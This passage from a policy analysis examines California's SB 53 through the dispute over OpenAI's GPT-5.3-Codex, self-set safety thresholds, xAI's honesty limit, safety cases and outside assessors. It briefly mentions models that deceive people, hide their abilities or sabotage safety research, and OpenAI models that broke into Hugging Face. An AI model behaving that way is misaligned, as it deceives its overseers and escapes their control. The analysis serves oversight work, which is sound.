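### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

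OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards at this level against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework and the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

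Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for working independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

This last point is persuasive even if OpenAI's reading was correct. The company explained its intended meaning in the same system card where it reported that the model didn't need the safeguards. That reading favoured the company, and readers can't tell whether it had settled on it before seeing the results. OpenAI also relied on substitute tests to rule out the autonomy capability, which it had said it lacked a definitive way to measure.

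The public record doesn't show who was legally right. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and a representative of that office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Nolan returned to the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*, which mentions no enforcement action. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But the models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

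A successful case might cost OpenAI little, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at the time at nearly $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public finding that a company had misled people about safety could hurt it more than the fines.

### When companies write the rules they must follow

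The dispute also shows that a law making voluntary frameworks binding gives companies another reason to choose low ratings if it enforces the consequences of a rating without checking the rating itself. OpenAI faced the allegation because it had rated the model High as a precaution. If it had rated the model below High, the framework would not have required the safeguards, and critics would have had to show that the rating was wrong.

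Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing some thresholds would have forced a commercially damaging slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account confirms that a company with a strong reputation for safety had a motive to report selectively, though it doesn't prove that the company did so.

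A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI published its own legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. At the time, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

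This may explain why Nolan described OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February but as voluntary in July. If SB 53's duty to follow a framework now applies to the newer document, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the older one without violating that duty. Falsely claiming to have kept the promise could still be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Which document this duty covers isn't settled, because OpenAI says that the two together describe its practices.

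Companies can also change a binding framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish any "material modification", with its reasons, within 30 days, so readers may learn of a change up to a month after the company made it, when a model may already be on sale. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define "material modification".

A company can avoid even a clear numerical limit if it can decide when the limit applies. In August 2025, before SB 53, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

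Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two bills in September. One sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. A software trade association opposed them, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

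An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but a vague framework is easy to follow. A state report in November went further, with proposals that include baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These proposals are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the questions California still has to answer.

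### OpenAI's safeguards and internal reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour once customers do. It is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them.

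A good safety case would make a rule-out easier to check, because the developer has to state each step between the test results and the conclusion. In biology, OpenAI would have to explain why a model that fails four design tests couldn't reach the Critical level through laboratory automation. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which contains OpenAI's early guidelines, covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. A safety case written to those guidelines might include little about why the company chose a particular test or checkpoint.

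OpenAI has published its early guidelines and a description of the stages. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them in September, so readers can see how it intends to reason but have no finished case to check. SB 53 wouldn't require OpenAI to publish one, since a summary of its assessments is enough.

OpenAI's internal reviews have also been hard to see from outside. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had many other times asked for more information before its final review. This is evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. If OpenAI's system cards recorded such requests, readers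 could see which evidence the committee had found too weak.

OpenAI has also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. Two days before the November post, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. An assessor who can talk to staff might learn of a test that the company ran but did not report. The benefit to the public will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

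### Which rules limit which choices

The table compares STREAM, the EU's Code and SB 53. California's ban on misleading statements applies to every row. New York's rules will probably resemble California's unless New York's regulator adds requirements.

| The developer's choice | STREAM (voluntary) | EU Code (for companies that sign) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | No rule | The company chooses and describes them to the regulator | The company chooses |
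| Which results to print | Covers only tests that appear in the report | Relevant results go to the regulator, and the public may get a summary | A summary of assessments made under the framework |
| Using part of a test | State the full length and how the developer picked the part | Describe the test to the regulator | No rule |
| Which checkpoint to test | Name it and estimate how it differs from the release | Describe the versions to the regulator | No rule |
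| When an update needs a new report | No rule | When capabilities change or a new integration adds risk | When the change is "substantial" under the company's own criteria |
| Elicitation | List the methods and limits | Describe the methods to the regulator, with random samples | No rule |
| Scoring and refusals | Explain unusual scoring and how far refusals affected the test | Describe the scoring to the regulator | No rule |
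| Where to set the bar | State it, and say whether it came before the results | The company sets its own risk levels | The company sets its own thresholds |
| How to reach the verdict | Say what evidence would have changed it | Justify it to the regulator | Summarise the results |
| Rewriting the framework | No rule | Send the new version to the regulator | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
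| What to keep secret | An independent body sees it and confirms it | The company may remove sensitive details from the public summary | Describe and justify redactions, and keep the original for five years |
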